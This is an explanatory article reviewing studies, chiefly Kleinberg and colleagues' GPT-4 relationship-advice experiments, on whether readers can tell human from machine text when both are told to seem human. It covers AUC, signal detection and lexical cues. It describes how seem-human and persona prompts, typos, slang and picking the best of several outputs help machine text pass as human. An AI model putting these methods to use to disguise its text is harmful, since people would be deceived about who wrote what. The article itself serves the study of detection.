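# Can people tell machine-written text from human-written text when the writers are trying to seem human?

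## The question and how detection is measured

Researchers have tested for several years whether people can tell machine-written text from human-written text. In most of those tests, the human writers had no reason to prove they were human, and the machine text came from an ordinary request. Detection may work quite differently when the human writers are trying to show they are human, the machine text is meant to pass as human, or both.

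In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can tell human advice from GPT-4's when both sources are told to seem human. Volunteers wrote at least 500 characters of advice to a friend whose twenty-year relationship was in trouble over cheating. GPT-4 wrote advice from the same instructions, which included the line "write advice that comes across as human-written, and not AI-generated". Other people then rated each text on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". In another version of the experiment, neither the volunteers nor GPT-4 were told to seem human. Readers separated the two sources well in that version, but much less well when the instructions asked for human-sounding advice.

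GPT-4 is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further, partly on example dialogues, to behave like an assistant. According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the model splits the prompt, which is the text a user gives it, into words and parts of words. It computes an internal state for each of them in several dozen successive layers and generates its answer from the state at the last position. That state can draw on everything earlier in the prompt, so one extra sentence can change the style of the whole answer without any change to the model itself.

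### What counts as an incentive

An incentive to seem human is any reason a writer has to be judged human. The simplest is an instruction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment, the plain instruction was only to write advice to a friend. The seem-human instruction added the goal of being judged human and a note that later participants would be the judges. The volunteers' pay did not depend on whether they were judged human.

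A bonus for correct identification gives participants a little more reason to try. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) ran text chats in which one person questioned a human and a machine at the same time and had to say which was which. The questioner and the human who answered each received 50 cents for taking part and another 50 cents if the questioner was right. Everyone in these chats could earn the bonus, so the experiment cannot show how much it affected the results.

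The threat of being caught can also give writers a reason to seem human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with access to a chatbot and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. Judges then saw pairs of pieces, one from a warned writer and one from an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The effect is small, and it is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests because the statistical test treated every answer as independent, although all of them concerned the same 41 documents. Both groups also pasted in the chatbot's words almost unchanged, and the warning carried no penalty.

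Outside the laboratory, writers can be penalized if their work is taken for AI, so both people who use AI and people who don't can have a reason to make their writing seem human. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detection tools had flagged her writing sample as machine-generated. She had written it herself, and she has since changed her style. To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a copywriter who adds slang and strings of exclamation marks to her own posts because she fears being accused of using AI, and a man who drafts with AI, then removes the dashes and leaves in an occasional typo.

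A language model has an incentive only in the sense that its prompt contains a goal, and the experimenter can observe how the output changes when that goal is included. Kleinberg and colleagues work in a tradition called machine behaviour, which studies models through experiments on their inputs and outputs and avoids attributing inner processes to them. Here, a "motivated" model is one whose prompt instructs it to seem human.

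### Four pairings of writers

A detection test can set the person against the model in four ways, because each can have an incentive or lack one.

| | Person has no incentive to seem human | Person has an incentive to seem human |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has a plain instruction** | The usual laboratory test | A writer who fears an accusation, compared with undisguised machine text |
| **Model has a seem-human instruction** | A disguised machine among people who suspect nothing | Both sides compete to be judged human |

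Much of the evidence that people are poor at detection comes from the top left cell or close to it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports some earlier results, including 50 to 52% correct on self-presentations, across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% correct on poetry, where guessing would give 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such comparisons may have been unfair to the human writers. The self-presentations were dating profiles, professional biographies and hospitality profiles. The study that used them ran before ChatGPT made language models widely known, so the writers had little reason to set themselves apart from a machine, and they were trying to make a good impression. If people can make their writing seem more human once they know they are being compared with a machine, these tests understate what people can convey, but whether they can do so needs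 separate evidence.

The model's default style can cause the opposite error. A model answering an ordinary request tends to write in this style, and readers who have learned to recognise it will do well. But anyone who wants machine text to pass as human can ask for a different style, so a detection score measured on default-style text may overstate how often readers would catch someone trying to fool them. In Rahimov and colleagues' two-way chats, questioners identified the machine in 27 of 29 games when the model had no special prompt, and in 22 of 31 when its prompt described a human persona with typos, slang and changes of mind. The samples are small and the model (Llama 3.2 1B) was very small, so the size of the drop should not be given much weight.

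These two errors push in opposite directions, so nobody can correct a result from the usual test just by adjusting it up or down. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right isn't enough either, because if detection gets worse between them, the model may have become more convincing or the people less convincing. Kleinberg and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because their readers rated each text on its own, which gives a separate score for each source under each instruction.

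### Accuracy, bias and forced choice

Here, a reader is a person who judges whether a finished text came from a human or a machine. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses "hit" for a machine judged to be a machine and "false alarm" for a human judged to be a machine. A miss is a machine judged to be human. False alarms and misses are the two errors a reader can make. McGraw's rejected sample was a false alarm, although software made the judgment.

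Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. It is easy to understand but can be misread, partly because it depends on the mix of texts. Laubrock's collection of German chat messages contains 239 messages by models and 61 by students, so a judge who answered "AI" every time would score about 80%. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, give the similar example of a doctor who tells every patient that they are free of a disease. If 1% of patients have it, the doctor is 99% accurate. They recommend that experiments present equal numbers of each kind of item.

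Bias, a reader's general tendency to give one answer rather than the other, affects results even when a test has equal numbers of human and machine writers. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) measured a bias towards "human" in people who judged social media posts. This bias produces many misses and few false alarms, whatever the reader's ability. It is a particular problem in tests that contain no humans. Rahimov and colleagues also ran a simpler version of their test, with a single chat in which the partner was always a machine. With the human persona in the prompt, 18 of 41 people answered correctly. This design cannot separate how convincing the model was from any tendency to answer "human" about everyone.

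Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, does separate them. It treats each text as producing some amount of evidence in the reader's mind, and the reader as answering "AI" when that evidence passes a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and let Φ⁻¹ be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations. Then

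d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d prime"), is sensitivity, which measures how well the reader can tell the two kinds of text apart; 0 means the reader cannot. The second, c, is bias, and positive values mean the reader leans towards answering "human". *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applied these measures to Turing-test judgements and found that questioners did better than chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but that their sensitivity differed markedly between the two models.

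Another way to deal with bias is forced choice, where the reader sees one human text and one machine text and has to decide which is which. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers this way. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot affect the result, because exactly one of the two texts is human. The setup is somewhat unrealistic, because an editor or a teacher rarely receives a submission together with a machine-written version.

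### AUC and what it means for one judgement

Kleinberg and colleagues had each reader rate a text's humanness from 1 (definitely AI-generated) to 5 (definitely human-written), with 3 for "not sure". Ratings record how confident readers are, which yes-or-no answers don't. Researchers usually summarize the ratings with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the scale.

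AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen human text has a higher rating than a randomly chosen machine text, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three human texts have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, and three machine texts have ratings of 4, 2 and 1. Of the nine possible pairs, the human text has the higher rating in seven, the same rating in one and the lower rating in one, so AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

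AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a reader who leans equally towards "human" on every text does not score lower for it. In Laubrock's pilot work, which used language models as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 16% of the machine-written chat messages as AI. Yet its confidence ratings put the messages in roughly the right order, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the wording of the question. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. Such a bias cannot produce a value below 0.5, so these scores mean that the model tended to rate human-written messages as more likely to be AI than machine-written ones.

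In the relationship-advice experiment, the readers' AUC was 0.83 when the people and the model both had the plain instruction and 0.62 when both had the seem-human instruction. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to choosing correctly 83% of the time between two texts, one human and one machine. That task is easier than judging a single text because the reader can compare the two, so the AUC is not the percentage of single texts that readers judged correctly.

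To get from AUC to accuracy on one text at a time, assume that the ratings of human texts and of machine texts each follow a normal curve and that the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov's formula for this case is AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The √2 is there because a comparison of two texts involves the random variation of both. Turned round, the formula gives

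d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best cut-off is halfway between the two curves, and the accuracy there is Φ(d′/2). Without the instruction to seem human, the AUC was 0.83, which gives a d′ of 1.35 and a best accuracy of about 75%. With the instruction, the AUC was 0.62, which gives a d′ of 0.43 and a best accuracy of about 59%.

These figures are the highest accuracies possible for a reader with no bias, and bias lowers them. If a reader with a d′ of 1.35 moves the threshold one standard deviation in favour of answering "human", the hit rate falls from 75% to 37%, the false-alarm rate falls from 25% to 5%, and accuracy drops to 66%, although the reader is as sensitive as before. The converted figures are also approximate, because a five-point scale only roughly matches a smooth normal curve.

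The AUC that Kleinberg and colleagues report also calls for caution because they computed it from the average rating of each text, which about 3.4 readers judged. Averaging cancels part of the disagreement between readers, which narrows both curves without changing the distance between their centres. Narrower curves overlap less, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, so a single reader would do worse than the small panel this result describes.

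How much worse a single reader would do depends on why the ratings vary. If the variation came entirely from independent disagreement between readers, averaging over 3.4 readers would multiply d′ by about 1.85. A single reader's best accuracy would then be roughly 64% instead of 75%, and 55% instead of 59%. If readers agreed perfectly and only the texts varied, averaging would change nothing. The actual effect is presumably between these two extremes.

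### When readers fail, do the texts still differ?

An AUC near 0.5 can arise because the human and machine texts overlap so that nothing in them reveals the source, or because they differ in ways that readers miss or misinterpret. Researchers often call both cases "indistinguishable", but better readers or tools can help only when the texts differ. Otherwise, evidence of the source has to come from outside the text.

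In the relationship advice, readers clearly missed differences that were there. Kleinberg and colleagues looked up how common each word was in a list of the 10,000 most frequent English words and took the average for each text. The model used rarer words than people did. Across the advice texts from their experiments, this average alone separated the sources with an AUC of 0.96 under the plain instruction and 0.92 under the seem-human instruction. By the same conversion as before, 0.92 corresponds to about 84% accuracy on single texts, compared with 59% or less for the readers. The seem-human instruction removed much of what readers noticed but left most of the difference in word frequency.

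That result covers one kind of writing and two versions of GPT-4, so the same statistic might do poorly elsewhere. But other evidence supports the wider point. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four automated detectors on 1,992 passages, from news and novels to restaurant reviews, with machine versions by four models. The best detector made almost no errors of either kind on passages of medium length or longer.

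## What happens when people and a model are both told to seem human

In the relationship-advice experiment, readers were much worse at telling people from GPT-4 once both had been told to seem human. Kleinberg and colleagues had expected the difference between the two to grow, because they thought people would make better use of the instruction than the model would. In all three of their experiments comparing people with a model, the instruction made the model's advice seem more human to readers, while people's advice seemed about as human as before. Study 1 is the simplest of the three, and Study 3 tests whether a differently worded instruction would help people more.

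### How Study 1 worked

The researchers recruited 587 writers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and randomly assigned 272 to the plain instruction and 315 to the seem-human instruction. Each writer read a few details about an invented relationship and typed advice of at least 500 characters. The twenty-year relationship in trouble over cheating was one of eight scenarios, which varied in whether the couple was heterosexual or homosexual, had been together for three months or twenty years, and was in trouble because of cheating or a move to another continent.

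People given the plain instruction had to write a short piece of advice telling a friend with relationship problems what to do in an upcoming confrontation that might end the relationship. The seem-human instruction contained the same request, the note about later judges and the goal of writing "a text that human participants will perceive as human written", but no hints about how to do that.

Every writer received £1.25. After writing, people answered a multiple-choice question about what their task had been, and the researchers excluded the 57 who got it wrong. This removed 5% of the people given the plain instruction and 14% of those told to seem human, leaving 259 and 271 texts. The second group probably lost more people because someone who had skimmed the seem-human instruction could easily pick the wrong answer "Write relationship advice".

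Because the exclusions were uneven, the two groups are less comparable than random assignment would have made them. But the exclusions probably left the seem-human group with writers who read instructions more carefully, which should have helped that group if it had any effect. The remaining writers in that group also knew they were supposed to seem human, so inattention is a poor explanation for how little their ratings changed.

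GPT-4 received the same instructions and produced one text for every human text. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), which reused these texts, identifies the version as "gpt-4-0125-preview", which dates from January 2024. For each request, the researchers randomly set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, so the texts range from fairly predictable to more varied. Length gave readers little help, because the median human text had 142 words with the plain instruction and 148 with the seem-human instruction, while GPT-4's medians were 154 and 159.

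The readers were 428 other people from Prolific, who received £2 each. Every reader rated ten texts, drawn at random from all 1,060, on the humanness scale from 1 to 5.

### Only the model's ratings rose

| Average humanness rating | Plain instruction | Seem-human instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.41 | 3.50 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 2.29 | 3.19 | +0.90 |
| Difference between people and GPT-4 | 1.12 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

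People's average rating was 2.6% higher when they were told to seem human, and GPT-4's was 39.3% higher. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, GPT-4's gain would be 70%. A better measure is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. It was 1.24 for GPT-4, which is very large for an experiment of this kind, and 0.10 for people, whose gain was not statistically significant.

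Statisticians call this pattern an interaction because the effect of the instruction depends on the source of the text. When both sources are averaged together, the texts with the seem-human instruction scored 3.34 and the texts with the plain instruction scored 2.85. That difference of about half a point does not match the instruction's effect for either people or GPT-4.

The instruction raised GPT-4's ratings by 0.90 points and people's by 0.09, so the gap between them shrank by 0.81 points, which is the size of the interaction. If the instruction had raised both by 0.90, people would still have been 1.12 points ahead, and readers would have told the two apart about as well as before, unless the ratings had reached the top of the scale. Without a real interaction, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

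The result for people is a bit less certain than the result for GPT-4, because it is harder to show that an effect is absent than that it is large. The 99% confidence interval for people's d runs from −0.12 to 0.33. At the top of that range, people would have gained about 0.3 points on the scale, a third of GPT-4's gain. With 530 human texts and the researchers' 1% significance threshold, the comparison would detect a d of 0.3 about 80% of the time but would usually miss one half that size, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But when Study 2 asked a new group of people for the same kind of advice, texts written with the seem-human instruction were rated 1.4% lower than those written without it, so I see no sign of a consistent gain.

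The averages and spreads that Kleinberg and colleagues report also make it possible to estimate the two pairings they did not test directly, in which only one side has the seem-human instruction. If the ratings in each group follow a normal curve, then

AUC = Φ(difference between the averages / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. For the two pairings with a measured AUC, this formula gives 0.83 and 0.61, close to the measured 0.83 and 0.62, so it should be a fair guide to the others.

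| AUC | People have the plain instruction | People have the seem-human instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 has the plain instruction** | 0.83 (measured) | about 0.86 (estimated) |
| **GPT-4 has the seem-human instruction** | about 0.58 (estimated) | 0.62 (measured) |

Changing GPT-4's instruction lowers the AUC by about 0.25, whichever instruction people are given. Changing people's instruction raises it by 0.03 or 0.04, which may be noise. Nearly all of the drop from 0.83 to 0.62 therefore comes from the change in the model's texts.

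### Detection got weaker but did not disappear

When people and the model were both told to seem human, readers still rated the human texts as more human on average. The AUC was 0.62, and its 99% interval (0.56 to 0.68) is entirely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

With the instruction to seem human, GPT-4's average rating rose from near "likely AI-generated" to just above "not sure". Ratings of individual texts varied widely. If they follow a normal curve, about a third of the texts GPT-4 wrote with this instruction scored higher than the average human text, compared with about 6% of those it wrote with the plain instruction.

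Human texts also scored higher than GPT-4 texts among the most convincing examples. For a separate experiment on empathy, Festor and colleagues selected the 50 human texts and the 50 GPT-4 texts with the highest humanness ratings, all written with the instruction to seem human. The human texts averaged 4.87, which means that nearly every reader answered "definitely human-written". The GPT-4 texts averaged 4.40, so they got that answer less often. Only three or four people rated each text, so some texts probably ranked this high because they happened to get generous readers, but that applies to both sources.

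Festor and colleagues asked new readers how satisfied they would be with the advice. GPT-4's 50 texts scored 4.02 out of 5 and the human texts 3.58, even though GPT-4's texts had been rated less human. GPT-4's advantage was similar whether the label named a human author, an AI author or no author.

### A different instruction and a newer model

People told to seem human may not know what to do differently. In Study 3, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore added the avoid-AI-style instruction, which asked writers not to write like a language model. They kept the plain and seem-human instructions for comparison. Study 3 was smaller than Study 1, with 250 human texts across the plain and seem-human groups, compared with 530.

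Human writers found the two special instructions equally difficult, and readers rated their texts about the same with either one as with the plain instruction. Both special instructions raised the ratings of GPT-4's texts. The effect of the seem-human instruction on GPT-4 was d = 1.06, slightly smaller than the 1.24 in Study 1.

Readers' AUC was 0.88 with the plain instruction, 0.69 with the seem-human instruction and 0.70 with the avoid-AI-style instruction. Under the same assumptions as before, readers judging single texts would be right at most about 80% of the time with the plain instruction and 64% with the other two. Detection was somewhat better than in Study 1 throughout, but it dropped by a similar amount when the model was told to disguise its writing. Telling a model to sound human seems to disguise its text about as well as telling it not to sound like AI.

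Study 3 also used OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4o, whose texts did not differ from GPT-4's in how human they seemed. This is only weak evidence about whether newer models generally seem more human, because the two came out within months of each other. In Study 4, which used only GPT-4o, the instruction to seem human raised ratings by 16.9% (d = 0.55), roughly half the effect in the earlier experiments.

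### What the design leaves open

The main reason for caution is that the writers in Study 1 were paid the same whether or not readers believed them. They also reported similar motivation to do well under both instructions, averaging 5.73 out of 7 with the plain instruction and 5.81 with the seem-human instruction. The study therefore tests what happens when willing writers get a new goal. It is weak evidence about a student facing a cheating charge or a ghostwriter about to lose a client, who might spend hours on a text and ask friends how it sounds.

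Tabach's warning about a detection tool came a little closer to a real threat. But about half of the small advantage that judges gave to warned writers came from one writer, who wrote both pieces without sending the chatbot a message. Judges chose those two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without them, warned writers won 52% of comparisons instead of 54%. About 1,800 comparisons remain, and guessing would produce a difference from 50% at least that large roughly 7% of the time.

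Tabach also reports that several warned writers stopped using the chatbot, while no unwarned writer did. A threat may work mainly by getting people to do their own writing. The writers in Study 1 were already supposed to be doing that, so they could not improve in this way.

The writing task limited people in other ways. Texts had to be at least 500 characters, or roughly 90 to 100 words, which ruled out the two-line reply that a real friend might send. The minimum probably did not force most writers to pad, because the typical text was about 50% longer. The friend was also invented, so nobody could mention a shared memory or something the friend had said last week. These restrictions make the comparison fairer, because people and GPT-4 had the same information and wrote texts of similar length. But they also remove advantages that people have when they write to someone they know.

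Some paid writers may have used a chatbot, which would make people look less distinctive than they are. The AUCs for average word frequency, 0.96 with the plain instruction and 0.92 with the seem-human instruction, give a rough limit on how many texts this could affect. Suppose a share p of the "human" texts came from a chatbot with the same vocabulary as GPT-4. When those texts were compared with GPT-4's, word frequency would pick them as the human ones only half the time, so the AUC could be at most 1 − p/2. So p is at most 8% with the plain instruction and 16% with the seem-human instruction. This check could miss a chatbot with a more ordinary vocabulary, but large-scale copying from GPT-4 or a similar model is unlikely.

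The study's design also limited the model. The researchers gave GPT-4 no examples of human advice and did not select its best texts. Someone trying to pass off machine text as human can ask for ten versions and send the most convincing. Since about a third of GPT-4's texts already scored above the human average, even moderately good selection could close much of the remaining difference. The AUC of 0.62 came from adding one passage to a prompt, so a determined user of the same model might do better.

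The mix of texts may also have affected readers. Each reader probably saw some of GPT-4's texts in its default style alongside the disguised ones. The obvious default-style texts could have made the disguised ones look more human by contrast, or taught readers to look for signs that the disguised ones lacked. If all the machine texts had been disguised, readers might have done better or worse, and it is hard to guess which.

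### Newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated Study 1 or Study 3 with models from 2025 or 2026. A few recent experiments cover parts of the question, but their results conflict.

Laubrock's German chat messages are the closest case in which newer models did badly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the machine messages in three versions. The basic prompt asked for a message that sounded natural and spontaneous, as in a real group chat. A second prompt added other messages by the same student as examples of style. For the third version, the models revised their messages after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. Human readers in a separate, unpublished experiment still reached an AUC of 0.82, about the same as readers in Study 1 reached with GPT-4's undisguised advice.

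This suggests that newer models do not automatically pass as human when a prompt asks them to sound natural. It doesn't show whether the prompts helped, because there was no comparison with a plain instruction. The students were not told to seem human, and the language, length and kind of writing were also different.

*PersonaFactory* (2026) suggests the opposite. Recent models rewrote messages to chatbots in the style of invented people, each with their own habits of punctuation, abbreviation and typing errors. AI experts then tried to tell such rewrites from messages by real users. They judged 59% of the rewrites to be human-written and were right 55% of the time overall, barely better than guessing. But the test had only 11 responses, spread over nine languages, and the models were restyling existing requests, which is easier to disguise than advice written from scratch.

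More detailed prompts seem to help models pass as human some of the time. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 people judged texts from 16 datasets in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. Prompts that explained how human and machine texts differ partly reduced the differences in more than half of the cases. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) found a similar effect in live conversation, where GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B passed with a persona prompt but did not pass reliably without one.

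Together, these results make it likely that prompts still affect how human a newer model seems, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much. The finding that people gain nothing from the same instruction has had even less testing. It comes from one research group's experiments with people writing in English.

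## What readers take as human, and how a model supplies it

The instruction to seem human contained no hints about style, yet it raised the humanness ratings of GPT-4's advice by almost a full point in Study 1. Explaining this requires knowing which features of a text readers treat as human and which of them the model changed. Laubrock analyses such judgements using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which separates how well a cue indicates the source from how much the judge relies on it. Readers can do badly because a text offers no valid cues, or because they ignore the valid ones or take them as evidence for the wrong source.

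### Shared beliefs, many of them wrong

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports the profile experiments mentioned earlier. The researchers took real dating profiles from OkCupid, professional profiles from the freelance site Guru and hospitality profiles from Airbnb, and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of GPT-4, to write similar ones. Readers correctly judged whether a profile was written by a person or a model only about half the time, and a $3 bonus for accuracy made no difference.

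Still, readers agreed with each other slightly more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. If answers split about evenly between two options, this means that two readers gave a profile the same answer about 54% of the time instead of 50%. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), a news article about the research, calls this "high agreement", which is too strong. The slight agreement means that readers shared some beliefs about what AI writing looks like, but their accuracy shows that these beliefs were of little use overall.

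When Jakesch and colleagues asked readers to explain a judgement, 40% of the explanations were about content, 28% about grammar and 24% about tone. People don't always know why they made a judgement, so the researchers also measured about 180 features of the profiles and kept the 15 most useful. They then fitted one statistical model to predict whether a reader would suspect AI and another to predict whether AI had written the profile.

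Readers correctly associated nonsense and repetition with AI, and conversational words with people. Four other cues misled them. They associated grammatical problems, long words and rare word pairs with AI, although human-written profiles had more of them. They also associated contractions with people, although machine-written profiles had more of those. Readers took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as human too, but neither was related to whether a person or a machine wrote the profile. Stanford HAI's article lists conversational language among the wrong cues, which doesn't match the paper.

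The misleading cues made readers less accurate. In a separate task, crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without having to guess who wrote them. A simple rule based on their marks classified 58.8% of the profiles correctly, about seven percentage points more than readers did when they judged the source directly. The rule combined the marks of two or three people, so a single reader who used only these cues would probably gain less.

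Shared beliefs also make readers predictable. Jakesch and colleagues generated many new profiles, scored them with programs trained on the earlier readers' answers, and drew 100 of each kind from the top fifth. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of human-written profiles and 51.6% of unselected machine profiles. One selected profile, meant to attract companies looking for freelancers, introduces a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa and adds, "I love to tell stories and make people smile with laughter." It is a weak pitch for work, but it uses many first-person pronouns and talks about family.

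The rise from 51.6% to 65.7% came from selecting texts, not from improving the language models. The scoring programs weren't very good at predicting individual answers. They got about 58% right, while always guessing "human" would have got about 54%. But selection uses only the highest-scoring texts, where several small tendencies add up. Some of the gain may have come from aligned cues, because the programs could also favour profiles without nonsense or repetition. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can beat people at seeming human, but not how much of this depends on readers' mistakes.

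### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4 had no scoring program to select its most convincing advice. In Study 5, Kleinberg and colleagues examined how the instruction to seem human changed its writing. They pooled the relationship advice from their first four studies, which included 1,085 texts by people and 1,421 by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, about 489,000 words in total. They compared how often particular words and phrases appeared, and used LIWC, a program that calculates the share of a text's words in categories such as emotion or time.

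With the plain instruction, the models often began with "Dear friend" and used words such as "challenging", "navigating" and "communication". With the seem-human instruction, they wrote "hey", "really" and "tough" instead. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect of the seem-human instruction was 0.84 for "hey" and −0.79 for "dear friend".

The table compares the models' main changes with what Jakesch and colleagues found about the same features, or closely related ones, in profiles.

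| Feature | Readers of profiles took it as | In the profiles it indicated | Models' advice with the seem-human instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational words | Human | Human | More (d = 1.86) |
| First-person singular words | Human | Neither | More (d = 1.31) |
| Long words | AI | Human | Fewer (d = −2.47) |
| Rare wording | AI | Human | More common words (d = 1.14) |
| Focus on the past | Human | Neither | More focus on the present (d = 1.51) |
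| Mistakes | AI | Human | No clear change in spelling |

In the first four rows, the models' writing shifted towards what readers regard as human, whether or not the cue actually indicated human authorship in the profiles. The models also used more internet slang, such as "lol" and "haha" (d = 2.34), and a less positive tone (d = −1.06). People's writing barely changed.

When a category hardly appears in a model's default style, its frequency barely varies between texts, so a few extra words per text may be enough to produce a d above 2. The very large effects here therefore don't mean that the models' advice was full of slang.

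Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the model may have an implicit representation of what makes writing seem human. The word counts also fit a more modest explanation, that the instruction to seem human suppresses much of the default assistant style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that three models, when revising people's essays, cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used 57 to 90% more adjectives, which made the writing more formal and less personal. GPT-4's changes when told to seem human go largely in the opposite direction. The more modest explanation would also explain why the instruction to avoid AI style worked about as well as the instruction to seem human in Study 3.

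### Information that readers left unused

When told to seem human, the models moved their vocabulary towards people's, but closed only about a third of the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues measured word rarity by the average position of a text's words on a list of frequent words, where a higher number means rarer words. With the plain instruction, people's texts averaged 719 and the models' averaged 1,216. With the seem-human instruction, the averages were 694 and 1,016. The remaining gap was large enough for word rarity alone to separate the sources with an AUC of 0.92, down from 0.96. In the three experiments that compared people with GPT-4, readers' AUC for advice written with the seem-human instruction was between 0.62 and 0.69.

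The likely reason is that almost every word in these texts is ordinary, and the difference appears only in an average over nearly 200 of them. A program can calculate that average, but a reader can't. Anyone can notice "Dear friend", but telling the model to seem human largely removed it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also correlated word rarity with the humanness ratings to check whether readers used it as a cue. The correlation was −0.56 with the plain instruction and −0.27 with the seem-human instruction, so they describe readers' use of the cue as half as pronounced in the second case. But these correlations may not show that readers used the cue, because the calculation mixes texts by people and models. With the plain instruction, people's texts had higher ratings and lower word rarity, so the two would be correlated even if readers noticed only "Dear friend".

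The size of this side effect can be estimated. Suppose that among texts from the same source, ratings have nothing to do with word rarity. With about equal numbers of human and machine texts, the rank correlation across all of them would then have the size

ρ = 3 × (AUC of the cue − 0.5) × (AUC of the ratings − 0.5)

Readers' AUC in the three experiments averaged about 0.86 with the plain instruction and 0.65 with the seem-human instruction. The formula gives correlations of about −0.50 and −0.19, a drop of 0.31, compared with an actual drop of 0.29. So the halving is roughly what would happen if readers had paid little attention to word rarity all along and the models had removed other, more obvious signs. Either way, the texts contained far more information about their source than readers used.

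Readers also seem to make little use of spelling mistakes. People made about 0.8 mistakes per 100 words with the plain instruction and 0.7 with the seem-human instruction, while the models made between 0.1 and 0.15. Mistakes alone separated the sources with an AUC of 0.69 with the plain instruction and 0.73 with the seem-human instruction, and readers scored below 0.73 in all three experiments with the seem-human instruction. But mistakes correlated with humanness ratings at only 0.19 and 0.07, slightly below the 0.21 and 0.10 that the formula predicts for readers who ignore spelling completely.

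Readers may have ignored mistakes because they disagree about what mistakes mean. In 7% of the explanations that Jakesch and colleagues collected, readers took errors as a sign of poor AI, and in 5% they took them as a sign of a fallible person. Expert readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, but that cue is easy to remove by prompting the model to include typos.

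Language models that judge texts can also fail to use information in their internal states. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on those states, recorded while several models processed German texts. The classifiers separated human from AI writing well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

Feature counts can miss things too. Tabach found no difference between warned and unwarned writers in vocabulary, sentence structure, pronouns or overlap with the chatbot's text, although judges slightly preferred the warned writers' pieces. The sample was only 41 documents, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected, but the judges may also have responded to something these measures didn't capture.

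### Why rare words pointed the other way

Rare wording was a sign of a human writer in the profiles but of a model in the relationship advice. Readers who believe that rare words suggest AI would have been wrong about the profiles and right about the advice. Kleinberg and colleagues point out this conflict but don't resolve it. There are at least three possible explanations, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

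One difference is how developers trained the models. Jakesch and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned to imitate real profiles, while GPT-4 had learned to be an assistant. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that davinci-002, an old model without assistant training, closely matched human writing on a dimension of style where most other models failed. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer models trained to follow instructions use a less varied vocabulary than people or earlier models without such training. A model with a less varied vocabulary can still use rarer words on average if it often repeats words like "navigating".

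The kind of writing probably matters as well. People have many reasons to use unusual words in a professional profile. One human writer in Jakesch and colleagues' data mentions Fortune 500 power companies and the fluid handling equipment industry. Someone advising a friend about a breakup has little use for such terms, so a model that writes formally will stand out in that setting.

The measures also differ. Jakesch and colleagues counted rare words and word pairs, while Kleinberg and colleagues averaged words' positions in a list of 10,000 common words. Many company names and technical terms are not on such a list, so the average could leave out the words that marked the profiles as human.

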